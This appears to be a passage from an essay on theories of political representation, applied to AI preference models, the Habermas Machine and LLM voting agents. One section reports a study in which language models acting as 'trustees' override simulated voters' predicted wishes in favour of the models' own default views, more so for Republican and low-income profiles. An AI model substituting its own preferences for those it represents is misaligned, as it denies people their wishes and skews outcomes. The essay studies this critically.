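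The proposal is a sketch and leaves open how to measure any of these quantities in real users. Its most practical suggestion is that requirements should increase with a system's influence. A tool that people consult briefly would need fewer safeguards than a companion they talk to every day. Under this approach, developers would have to say which changes in people they consider acceptable and why, instead of defending a learned function by claiming that it leaves people unchanged.

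### Keeping a model advisory

Institutions can also restrict what people do with a learned function. A committee that allocates kidneys could treat a prediction of public opinion as guidance, alongside medical and legal advice, then make its own decision and give reasons. Talat and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which models mainly assist human decision-makers. They compare such models to seat belts, which make cars safer without any sense of ethics.

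A disclaimer does little to restrict how people use a model. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's developers added one to its website within days of its release, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes before asking a question. The site warned people not to treat the outputs as advice. The public still submitted more than four million queries, although many visitors may have been looking for absurd answers rather than guidance. The warning also did not stop researchers from building Delphi into other systems.

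A committee would need the authority and time to reject a model's output, and outsiders would need to know how often it did. If the committee always follows the scores, the scores determine the decisions in practice. To detect whether the function is influencing the values it is meant to describe, the developers could regularly question people who have never used the system. Their judgements would test the function more independently than regular users' would, though its effects could still reach them through friends and the media.

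Safeguards like these can keep a model of public opinion descriptive while it informs important decisions, but they don't make a reward model advisory during RLHF. Developers can penalise large changes, stop the training or refit the scores. Between those interventions, training makes higher-scoring answers more likely over many thousands of examples, without anyone considering whether to act on the scores.

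## Mirroring and interpreting in theories of political representation

A committee that acts on other people's behalf has to decide how closely to follow their wishes, which may be vague or conflicting. Political theorists treat this as a question about political representation, in which one party stands for another. This sense of representation is unrelated to the representation theorems of decision theory.

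A representative can mirror people by reproducing their expressed preferences or by sharing their characteristics. She can also interpret them by judging what they want, need or would endorse, though others may dispute her judgement.

Suppose the member of parliament for a fishing port has to vote yes or no on a wind farm off its coast. In a survey, 70% of the port's residents say they want more well-paid jobs and 65% say they want the town to stay as it is, so at least 35% must want both. The wind farm has 54% support when the question mentions the jobs it would bring, but only 43% when the question mentions the fishing grounds it would close.

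### Pitkin's kinds of representation

Most later work starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates several things people mean when they call someone a representative. Formal representation concerns the rules for how a representative gets the position (authorisation) and how the people she represents can remove or punish her (accountability). Descriptive representation means that she resembles them or has lived as they have. Symbolic representation means that she stands for them, as a monarch may stand for a nation. Substantive representation means that she acts for them.

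| Kind | Why the member counts as the port's representative | What follows for the wind farm vote |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | She won the election, and voters can remove her at the next one | Nothing |
| Descriptive | She grew up in the port and worked on its boats | Nothing directly, though she may guess that others feel as she does |
| Symbolic | Residents see her as an emblem of the town | Nothing, provided they go on accepting her |
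| Substantive | She acts in residents' interests and is responsive to their wishes | She has to weigh the jobs, the fishing grounds and what residents say about both |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, every kind of representation except the formal one implies a standard for judging representatives. A symbolic representative does well if people accept her, and a descriptive one does well if she accurately resembles the people she represents. Neither standard concerns what she does in office.

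Pitkin's main objection to relying on likeness is that a portrait, however accurate, doesn't act, so nobody can ask it to justify a decision. Voters hold a representative to account for what she does, and she can't justify a vote by saying that she resembles them. In the port, likeness wouldn't even produce a decision, because a representative who resembled the residents perfectly would, like many of them, want both new jobs and an unchanged town.

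Early studies of legislators supported the point. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) describes Irene Diamond's research on New Hampshire, which then had more women in its legislature than any other state. The state paid legislators $200 a year in 1972, and the job attracted many older homemakers who didn't want a political career. Most of the women in the legislature did not see themselves as acting for women.

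### Delegates, trustees and the voters of Bristol

If acting for people is what matters in representation, theorists must still decide whose judgement should guide the representative. A delegate follows her constituents' expressed preferences, while a trustee follows her own view of the best course.

The classic statement of the trustee view is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774 after he won one of the city's two parliamentary seats. Henry Cruger, who had won the other seat, had just told the crowd that he favoured binding instructions from voters to their members. Burke disagreed, though he said that constituents' wishes should have "great weight" with a representative, who should always put their interests before his own. But the representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and he would betray them if he sacrificed it to their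 opinion.

Burke gave two main reasons why voters' instructions should not bind a member of Parliament. The first was that lawmaking requires reasoning, and instructions settle the matter before the debate begins, so the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He accepted that the voters' will should prevail over the member's if government were only a matter of will. The second was that Parliament was an assembly of one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, so a member for Bristol should resist a local interest or a hasty local opinion that was plainly opposed to the good of the whole.

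The first reason is stronger than the second for anyone who doubts that a nation has a single interest. A resident who answers a survey about the wind farm hasn't heard the fisheries scientists or seen the amendments, and might answer differently after doing so. The second reason would let the member sacrifice the port to the country's need for electricity, and some residents would not call that representing them at all.

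Burke acted on his principles by supporting freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of many Bristol merchants. By 1780 he had no hope of winning in Bristol again, so he withdrew from the poll and stayed in Parliament by taking a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

Being a delegate is hard when residents' wishes are unclear. Whether the port's member followed the 54% or the 43%, she would be choosing between two wordings. A local referendum would give her a single instruction, but someone would have to write the question. Even then, she wouldn't know how residents wanted her to vote on a late amendment that halved both the wind farm's size and the number of jobs. A trustee can easily reach a decision without instructions, but she has difficulty showing residents that she judged their interests and didn't simply follow her own taste.

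The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the old debate over trustees and delegates treats three separate questions as one: whether a representative aims at the good of everyone or of one part, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the threat of losing office affects her. The port's member could aim only at the port's good, rely on her own judgement about what that is, and still worry about the next election. She would be a trustee in relying on her own judgement, but closer to a delegate in the other two respects.

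### Responsive, but able to judge

Pitkin thought that each side had grasped part of what representation means. If the member only passes on instructions, nobody is representing the port, because its residents are in effect acting for themselves through a messenger. If she ignores their wishes, she may be governing them well, but they are not acting through her. Pitkin's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a representative promotes the interests of people who can act and judge for themselves, in a way they don't object to. She need not literally act on their wishes, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

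She may therefore vote against what most residents say they want. But she should not be persistently at odds with them, and when she departs from their wishes she should give them a good explanation of why their interests required it. Suppose she votes for the wind farm because the fish stocks are collapsing and the fleet will shrink whatever Parliament does. That reason concerns the residents' interests, and they can check it and reply. If she said only that the country needs electricity, she might justify the vote, but she wouldn't explain how it represented them.

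In later work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as punishment from an older sense of giving an account. Some accounts run in one direction, as when the US Supreme Court publishes an opinion. In others, both sides ask and answer questions and find out whether they still agree. The member could post a statement online or spend an evening in the fishermen's hall, but she could learn only in the hall that she has misunderstood what residents meant by wanting the town to stay as it is.

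The weak point in this answer is the notion of an interest. Pitkin observes that for Burke an interest had "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality", so a wise member could discover it much as a surveyor measures the height of a hill. Her own account allows for both what people want and what is good for them whether or not they want it. Theorists still have not agreed on a definition of interests that researchers could apply, so many political scientists study expressed preferences instead. This does not solve the member's problem, because the residents' expressed preferences gave the member no guidance.

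### Acting on what voters will later approve

Delegates, and candidates who keep their campaign promises, act on what voters have already said. In 2003 Mansbridge named three forms of representation that don't work this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each of them.

In anticipatory representation, a legislator acts on what she thinks voters will reward at the next election. The port's member might vote for the wind farm because she predicts that 60% of residents will be glad of it once the jobs arrive, although no such majority exists today. She is responding to a preference that people don't yet have, and she has three years to bring it about by explaining the policy, steering the first contracts to local firms, or misleading people about the fish. The quality of the communication between her and the voters before they next judge her therefore matters most here,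 and comparing her vote with today's opinion would miss it.

In gyroscopic representation, a legislator relies on her own principles and experience, and voters exert control by choosing someone who already thinks as they do. In 1981, Mansbridge asked Illinois legislators how they knew what their constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. One rural member said that his constituents "were brought up the same way that I am", and he saw no need to consult them. His approach worked only as long as he was right about the resemblance, and without consulting them he had no way to find out if he was wrong.

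Surrogate representation crosses district boundaries. An aide to Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, said that Leland had to be the Black congressman "for the entire Southwest". People outside his district could not vote for or against him.

Recent evidence suggests that legislators often follow their own views when these conflict with their constituents'. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found that legislators voted with their ideology in 72% of such conflicts. They were no more likely to side with citizens if they came from a competitive district or if term limits allowed them to run again. This counts against the view that the prospect of the next election makes representatives follow their constituents' preferences. The 72% covers only conflicts, which are rarer when voters choose legislators who share their views, so it doesn't show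 that voters usually fail to get what they want.

### When likeness helps

Mansbridge accepts that a representative's main job is to advance people's substantive interests, and that likeness is valuable mostly when it serves that purpose. She defends descriptive representation on the grounds that it serves those interests in certain circumstances.

She begins by arguing that most of Pitkin's criticism applies to making a whole legislature a miniature of the population, which would in practice require a lottery and would probably make legislators somewhat less skilled. Few people propose that. The usual proposal is selective and would raise the number of representatives only from particular groups that something in the electoral system has kept out.

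Critics ask why left-handers and redheads shouldn't have seats too. Mansbridge answers by separating two functions of a legislature. When it adds up votes to settle a conflict of interests, a right-handed member who fears losing left-handers' votes will serve them well enough. When it deliberates, it needs people who know things that others don't, so left-handers should be heard when the subject is the design of surgical instruments. To decide which groups should get extra seats, she suggests asking whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them out, which hasn't happened to redheads.

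Likeness helps most where people distrust outsiders. In 1970 Birch Bayh was perhaps the US senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment. He offered its supporters an alternative wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment, and they rejected it as a weakening. They didn't trust him, and trusted him less after a young man on his staff reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks his wording would have resolved an uncertainty that later became a main cause of the amendment's defeat in the states. She also thinks a woman senator might have talked it through with them successfully. This is a guess, and she allows that the supporters might have kept their wording anyway. The broader evidence is mixed. One study found that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also African American, but a replication with women found no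 such difference.

The other circumstance is when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties or candidates to have taken positions on it. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms attached to an unrelated bill a renewal of the design patent for the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat the renewal. As Mansbridge points out, Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned the matter in her campaign, and she had no reason to fear punishment from voters, because without her the measure would have passed unnoticed. She had no instructions from voters, but noticed the flag because of an experience she shared with many of the people she spoke for.

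Suppose that many deckhands in the port are recent migrants whose visas depend on their jobs. They distrust officials, and the survey covered wages, fish and the look of the town but not visas. A representative who had once been in their position might think to ask what happens to a deckhand's visa when the boat stops sailing. Such a representative would still have to interpret the deckhands' interests, but likeness to them would make that interpretation better informed.

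Mansbridge also describes drawbacks, the largest of which is "essentialism", the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody outside the group can have. In the 1980s one Black congressman, William Gray, declined to back the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, while another, George Crockett, condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. Congress represented African Americans better with both men than it would have with either alone. Likeness can also make voters less watchful. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that his constituents' loyalty was "shameless" and that they did not exercise "any vigilance" about his performance.

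### The representative claim

When people's interests have not yet taken shape, a representative who puts them into words does more than find out what people want. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that this is the normal case. He objects that Pitkin examines the representative closely but takes the represented as given, and that the delegate and trustee models both assume interests that someone can know. In his view, a politician has to "read in" an account of a constituency's interests and can't "read off" what they are.

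Saward therefore describes representation as making claims. A maker claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. The table applies his terms to the port and to one of his own examples, a claim about the singer Bono.

| Part | The port | Saward's example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker: who makes the claim | The member of parliament | Anyone who says that Bono speaks for indebted countries |
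| Subject: who is said to represent | The member herself | Bono |
| Object: the represented, as the maker portrays them | A working port that needs new industry | Societies in need of debt relief |
| Referent: the actual people | Everyone who lives in the port | Everyone who lives in those societies |
| Audience: who receives the claim | The port's voters | Western politicians |

The argument depends mainly on the distinction between the referent, which is the residents themselves, and the object, which is a description of them. The residents exist whatever anyone says about them, but the member describes them as "a working port that needs new industry", and a rival could use the same survey to describe them as "a historic fishing community". Each description also favors the politician who offers it. The member's years in the boatyards qualify her to speak for voters who accept that they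 live in a working port, while a candidate from an old fishing family looks better to voters who see a historic fishing community.

Saward thinks that politicians have to build their claims from ideas that the audience already recognises, and that the audience may reject these claims. At the 2005 British election the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and in Saward's judgement the result did not support this. People can also "read back" a claim by disputing how it portrays them, or by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" But a claim can also silence people, because once someone is widely accepted as a group's voice, it may seem unnecessary to hear from the group.

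The audience for a claim to represent people can differ from the people represented. For example, if Western politicians accept Bono as a spokesman for people in indebted countries, he gains influence over debt policy, though those people may never have heard his claim.

Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, corrects the theory by distinguishing two relations covered by the verb "represent". One person can act for another, which involves two parties, or can portray another as something, which involves three terms, as when the member represents the residents as a working port. The people she acts for existed before she spoke, even if nobody thought of them as a working port until she did, so she can still owe them a response.

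### How representatives help to form a constituency

Disch (2011) notes in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* that political scientists expect a democracy to respond to citizens' preferences but find that those preferences depend on context, much as psychologists found with bets and prices. Disch faults the expectation, whereas many conclude that citizens lack the competence democracy requires. She argues that if people commonly form political preferences in response to what leaders and parties say, then a theory that requires the preferences to come first misdescribes democracy.

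Disch's claim is about groups as well as individuals. *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* cites research suggesting that political groups form and define their interests in response to proposals that representatives initiate "from the top down". Before the bill, the port may have contained boatbuilders short of orders, school-leavers planning to move away, and parents who wanted them to stay, none of whom thought of the others as allies. A campaign for the wind farm could bring them together as people with a common interest in new industry, and some would come to want the wind farm because they had joined the campaign.

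This approach, which theorists call constructivist, doesn't have to treat such influence as a defect. Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) introduces Disch as someone who sees representation as a catalyst for popular mobilisation. People with no organisation and no shared name for their problem are easy to ignore, and a leader who gives them both may increase their power. The migrant deckhands would gain a good deal if someone described them for the first time as a group with a claim on Parliament.

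### If representatives shape the preferences they answer to

Suppose 45% of residents favour the wind farm, and the member could raise that to 60% in either of two ways before she votes for it. She could tell people that the turbines won't affect fishing, knowing this is false. Or she could publish a map of the closures, argue that the jobs are worth it, and take questions from fishing crews. In both cases her vote matches the majority's preference. If responsiveness means only that policy matches preference, she is equally responsive in both, so the term can't be used to distinguish leadership from manipulation.

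This is the most serious objection to constructivism. Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, says the theory seems to confirm the elitist view that nobody can understand voters' preferences apart from the strategic manoeuvres of elites. Others call the approach a "normative dead end". If the member helped form the residents' opinions, it is hard to see why those opinions should bind her, or what she would betray by ignoring them.

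The objection is weaker against a moderate constructivism than against an extreme one. Howard failed to persuade voters of his portrait, so politicians evidently don't control what people come to want. The origin of a preference also doesn't settle whether it deserves respect, since someone who learned from a teacher to care about rivers really does care about them. But moderate constructivists still have to explain what was wrong with the lie about fishing. They can't object simply that it changed people's minds, because the honest campaign did that too.

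### Tests of a legitimate interpretation

Constructivists reply by examining how people came to accept a claim. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Saward proposes that a claim is provisionally legitimate if there is evidence that the appropriate constituency accepts it under reasonable conditions of judgement. He looks at whether institutions connect the claimant to the people concerned, whether those people confirm the claim or could do so, and whether the claimant seems independent of other interests. The port's member passes the first test because she holds the seat. She would have trouble passing the third if the wind company had paid for her campaign.

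Disch asks about the whole setting in which people form their views: who gets to make claims, whom the claims target, how they become public, and what chance people have to respond. She measures legitimacy by reflexivity, roughly the degree to which a political system leads citizens to examine how they acquired their preferences. The two campaigns in the port differ on this measure because support won by the lie would fall if residents learned how the member had won it, while residents persuaded by the map of closures already know how the member won their support and still give it.

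Rival claims make such examination more likely. A resident who hears only about a "working port" may not notice that this is only one way to portray the place. If the fishermen's association describes a "historic fishing community" instead, she can compare the two portrayals and see what each leaves out. The comparison is less useful if one side owns the local newspaper, and it doesn't help the deckhands if neither side mentions them. Fossen, who treats representation as a practice of interpreting interests, argues in *Representative Democracy and Civil Disobedience* that breaking the law can be a democratically justified response when representation fails. A harbour blockade, for example, might be the first time anyone asks the deckhands what they want.

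These replies largely succeed in separating manipulation from leadership, but they commit the constructivist to at least one standard that doesn't come from representatives' claims, which is that people should be able to judge how others portray them. "Reasonable conditions of judgement" must exclude lies, intimidation and a monopoly on information, and people's acceptance of that exclusion can't justify it, because acceptance is what the test is meant to assess. Acceptance by a majority also doesn't protect everyone else. Most residents might freely endorse a plan that strands the deckhands, and objecting to it requires appealing to the deckhands' rights or interests, which brings back part of what Pitkin was trying to capture.

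The tests apply more readily to a system than to a person, because even an honest member can't supply the rival claims on her own. Pitkin had taken a similar view in an essay also titled *Political Representation*. She says that a representative should be neither an independent expert nor a mere agent carrying out a commission, and that political representation is a feature of the system, not of an individual.

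Withdrawing acceptance is the remaining safeguard. It is familiar for elected representatives but much weaker for people who speak for others without holding office. In a 2024 account set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can make someone a group's representative simply by treating them as one, without the group's consent or even the person's knowledge. If journalists always ring the same retired skipper for the port's opinion, residents cannot vote him out. Salkin would require an audience to make sure beforehand that the speaker knows enough, is willing, has the group's authorisation, and faces no unanswered objection to playing the part. She concedes that these conditions are hard to meet. She also expects the speaker to consult the group, be open about what he says for it, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent.

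Even an election comes too late to correct some decisions. If residents decide after four years that their member misread them, they can replace her. Her successor can restore a bus subsidy but can't bring back a fleet whose owners have sold their boats. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more the member's reading of residents has to be tested before she votes on it.

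## AI systems as representatives of people's preferences

Residents of the port know who claims to speak for them, and they can vote her out. When a developer trains a language model on preference data and describes it as aligned with human values, it is harder to tell who is making the claim. In Saward's terms, the developer is the maker of the claim, while the model only produces the answers. The developer chose the annotators, the instructions and the way of pooling labels, and it tells the public whose values the answers reflect.

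The developer usually represents far more people than it asked. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats alignment as a form of democratic representation, in which labels are a sample of humanity's judgements, much as a jury is a sample of citizens. For questions with two possible answers, Qiu proves that if the sample is large enough, a model will very likely agree with about the same share of judgements in the population as in the sample. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of labels that is enough to guarantee this. But the theorem assumes that the developer draws people at random from the population it wants to represent, and data companies don't recruit annotators that way.

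People have few ways to reject the claim that an assistant represents their preferences. Suppose a parent who picked one answer over another for its traditional script later hears that the finished assistant reflects what people prefer. The parent can complain or stop using it, but can't withdraw that choice or find out which other choices outweighed it. Someone who has never used the assistant may not know that anyone has claimed to speak for them.

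### An indeterminate collective will

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no data, however good, could make the claim true, because a population has no single will that exists apart from the procedures people use to find it. Defensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as they did for the seven people ranking three answers. What people say they want also depends on the setting. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answerable to their neighbours, and neither result is obviously the people's real will. Theorists also disagree about what a general will would be. Rousseau identified it both with the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and with what each citizen would decide after due reflection. Revel and Pénigaud think experience of lasting conflicts of interest has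 discredited this ideal.

Measured preferences depend on the procedure used to elicit or combine them, but this alone doesn't prove that the procedure constructs them. Two clocks can disagree even when there is a correct time. The argument for construction is stronger for a population than for one person. A student may have preferred the safe bet before anyone asked, but it is hard to see how a population could have had a ranking before somebody combined its members' views.

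Revel and Pénigaud say that tools such as polls can offer "reasonable representations" of public opinion, which are non-arbitrary, interpretive and fallible. They don't conclude that all accounts of public opinion are equally good. Suppose a system summarises the port's views as "residents will accept turbines if the best fishing grounds stay open". The summary is non-arbitrary if it would change when residents changed their minds. It is interpretive because it offers residents an account of what they want, which they can use to think about themselves. Another fair summary might have stressed their distrust of the wind company. It is fallible because it may be wrong, and nobody should mistake it for the residents' will. Revel and Pénigaud compare such a summary to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't prescribe a route.

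Two criteria have been proposed for tools that summarise citizens' views. Under the mirror criterion, citizens should be able to recognise themselves in the result, because people need to see themselves as a public to govern themselves as one. An interpretation can meet this criterion without copying anyone's words. Under the reflective criterion, people should think about their own aims alongside other people's conflicting values and reach a considered judgement.

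Ordinary polls meet only the mirror criterion, because they collect whatever opinions people have ready, on options the pollster wrote. Deliberative polls meet both criteria. Organisers poll a representative sample of people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. But the options are still fixed in advance, and the result is what the public might think after such a discussion, not what it thinks now.

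Online platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh let participants write statements and vote on one another's. The software looks for "bridging" statements, which have support from groups that usually disagree. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve another. The second counts as more bridging because at least 30% of each party approves it, compared with only 10% of Republicans for the first. If the parties are the same size, however, 45% of people approve the first statement and 32.5% approve the second. Presenting the second as the group's common ground may be useful, but it depends on a view of what makes a statement representative that the participants may not share.

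### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024 to help small groups find statements that their members can agree on. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who holds that democratic decisions draw their legitimacy from public reasoning. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, the process runs as follows:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question.
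2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. Personalised reward models predict how much each participant would like each candidate. They learn from rankings that the participants gave earlier on an unrelated issue.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks out the leading candidates.
5. Participants rank the top four themselves, and the same rule selects a winner.
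6. Participants write revisions to the winning statement, and steps 2 to 5 run again.

Participants state their preferences in steps 1, 5 and 6, and the system infers them in steps 3 and 4. Participants rank only the candidates selected using these inferences. If a reward model wrongly predicts that a fisherman would dislike a compromise on night-time closures, he may never see it. He could still propose it when he revises the winning statement, but only if he thinks of it.

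The revision step lets participants change their minds as well as the text, so Revel and Pénigaud say the Habermas Machine meets both criteria. They still find its name misleading. For Habermas, people change their attitudes by giving reasons to one another, whereas these participants never meet and learn about each other's views only through the group statement. "A mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation," they write. The method would also be hard to use with a whole town, since the tests used groups of about five and each participant needs a personal reward model.

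Revel and Pénigaud sketch an alternative called an AI Reflector. A language model would talk with each person, ask for their reasons, and offer facts, testimony and opposing arguments. It would then summarise where people agree and where their differences can't be reconciled, perhaps without predicting anyone's scores. Nobody has yet shown that this works for thousands of people. The process of turning opinions into a summary would be harder to inspect than in the Habermas Machine, and a chatbot that prompts people to reflect could also steer them.

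### Guidance or binding decisions

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and works out from the answers who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud ask why a sophisticated AI system shouldn't replace voting, given that elections also represent the collective will imperfectly.

One of their answers is that voters can understand a count. Each person knows that every ballot has the same weight, and knows that everyone else knows it. Nobody can check in this way that a language model weighted every opinion equally. Another answer is that somebody has to be accountable for a decision. People can hold an official to her principles and blame her for misapplying them. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any summary, so its justification is poor evidence of how it produced the summary.

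Revel and Pénigaud's remaining objection would apply even to a system that everyone could inspect. If people believed that the system knew their will better than they did, they would have no standing to dispute its verdict. Opponents of a policy would seem to be resisting something they themselves wanted. Following the political theorist Bernard Manin, the two argue that representative government depends on a gap between the people and those who act for them. Because no representative can claim to embody the people completely, the people can always say that she misunderstood them.

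These arguments count against letting a system's output take effect by itself, but they don't rule out a binding vote on a text that a system drafted. If the port held a referendum on a compromise from the Habermas Machine, residents could read the proposal, vote it down and count the ballots. The system would still influence which compromise reached the ballot, as the author of any referendum question does, but the authority would come from the vote.

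Revel and Pénigaud therefore want such tools to serve what Habermas calls the informal public sphere, where people discover problems and reasons in cafés, unions and newspapers without having to decide anything. Parliaments and courts would still make and justify binding decisions.

### Simulated delegates and trustees

An assistant that votes, buys or negotiates for someone has to act, so it can't only guide that person's reflection. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an assistant's choices would depend on whether its designers told it to follow people's wishes or to judge their interests. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a biography, and used four language models to vote for them on 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five were policies on which experts largely agree, including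 vaccination and free trade.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would serve the voter in the short and the long term, and the researchers combined its estimates with a formula:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha\,u_{\text{short, yes}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long, yes}}$$

The formula for no has the same form, and the trustee votes for whichever option scores higher. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the long term counts, to 1, where only the short term does. Suppose a model is voting on behalf of a low-paid driver on whether to restrict carbon emissions. It scores yes at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and no at 60 and 50. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, no wins 58 to 48. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, yes wins 72 to 52. The estimates are the same in both cases, so whoever sets $\alpha$ determines how the driver's trustee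 votes. In a second version, the model scored each option for six five-year periods, and the researchers gave later periods less weight.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model about every policy without reference to any voter. They call these answers the model's default.

| What the researchers measured | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's votes that match its default on contested policies | 63% | 83% |
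| Support for more immigration, average of four models | 59% | 92% |
| Support for limiting carbon emissions, average of four models | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Votes for Republican profiles that match the default on contested policies | 19% | 62% |
| Votes for Democratic profiles that match the default on contested policies | 92% | 86% |

When the models judged what was good for people in the long run, their choices mostly moved towards the ones they would have made by default. Those defaults leaned liberal on contested policies, so models acting as trustees were much more likely to depart from the predicted vote for Republican profiles than for Democratic ones. Their choices also moved further towards the default for profiles with incomes below $50,000 than for those with incomes above $100,000.

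The researchers present closer agreement with experts as a benefit to weigh against this bias. On carbon emissions, genetically modified food and most of the other expert topics, the trustees moved towards the scientific or economic consensus. However, every model's default already matched the experts on all five policies. The gain in accuracy and the increase in bias could therefore both come from a drift towards the default, which would increase accuracy wherever the default is right. An issue on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong would help to show whether the trustees move towards expert opinion or only towards the default, but the experiment didn't include one.

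No real voters took part, so nobody can tell whether the delegates predicted anyone's vote correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. Pitkin expected a representative who departs from people's wishes to give them a good explanation, but no voter in this study could receive one or object to it. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people whether they would endorse a trustee once they understood the trade-off. They also found that the two larger models changed their votes more between the delegate and trustee roles than the two smaller ones did. All four models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

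### Standing in for one person in a group

Most research on AI representatives tests whether a model reproduces what a person said or chose. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead define a good digital representative as one whose participation leads a group to an outcome its members would judge to be as good as if the person had taken part.

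Copying someone's words exactly would be more than this requires. If a resident writes angrily to the council and her stand-in makes the same points politely, the council may reach the same decision. Near-perfect copying could also be too little, because a small omission early in a discussion can grow in importance as others respond. Jarrett and colleagues measure the failure of a stand-in as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}[Q(\omega)],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi},\tau}[Q(\omega)]\Big)$$

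Here $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves with one or more stand-ins, and $\tau$ is the decision procedure. $Q(\omega)$ is how good the outcome $\omega$ is for each person, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two expected results. Taking the maximum means the stand-in must do well under the least favourable procedure and measure of benefit among those considered.

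The researchers tested the idea with data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of three to five people in Britain wrote opinions, read a draft consensus and criticised it. They trained language models on 1,332 of these sessions to write the criticisms, then tested them on sessions with 462 other people. One participant had warned that a harsh wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model, which was given the participant's original opinion, accepted the draft but added that the tax should not be severe enough to make people leave. A smaller one wrote only that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well".

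When trained models wrote the criticisms in place of one person or everyone, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when the models lacked this training. Another AI model made these predictions, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the most solid test. People also still wrote the opening opinions, so no model stood in for a person throughout the process.

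Another weakness of the outcome standard is that a stand-in can pass because the procedure would have ignored the real person too. According to an AI judge that compared the final statements, replacing a single criticism made little difference, whichever model wrote the replacement. The researchers attribute this to the mediating model, which they observed disregarding outlying criticisms. If the port's council never acts on what migrant deckhands say about their visas, a stand-in that never mentions visas produces the same outcome as a deckhand who does. Considering many procedures, as the full definition does, would guard against this, but the experiment used only one.

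Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulation, such as testing a voting procedure before using it with people, and don't recommend them as substitutes for human accountability. Matching outcomes is a sensible aim for simulation, but it is less suited to deciding who may speak for a deckhand, who has an interest in being heard even when the decision goes against him.

### What people lose when an agent takes part for them

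Other researchers do propose agents that would take part in politics on people's behalf. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes personal "digital twins" trained on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between two proposals at a time, drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on these choices predicted a person's other choices more accurately than the rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. The predictions evidently captured opinions that cut across party lines, which a vote for one candidate can't express.

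Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that an agent of this kind might follow a citizen's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. They object that it treats those preferences as static, because it extrapolates from an initial survey and the citizen might have changed her mind since. Developers could partly fix this by questioning people again, but repeated surveys wouldn't replace discussion between opponents. A resident who wants the wind farm may soften her position after hearing a skipper explain what the closures would cost him. Lazar and Manuali think such discussion produces better-considered opinion and is also valuable in itself, because it lets people form a collective view through their own exchanges.

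They also argue that people can't develop civic virtue by handing politics to an agent. In the tradition they draw on, taking part in public life is part of a good life, so citizens would lose something even if the agent were perfectly accurate. Society could lose too, because political argument reveals hidden information and active citizens invent proposals that no one could derive from existing preferences.

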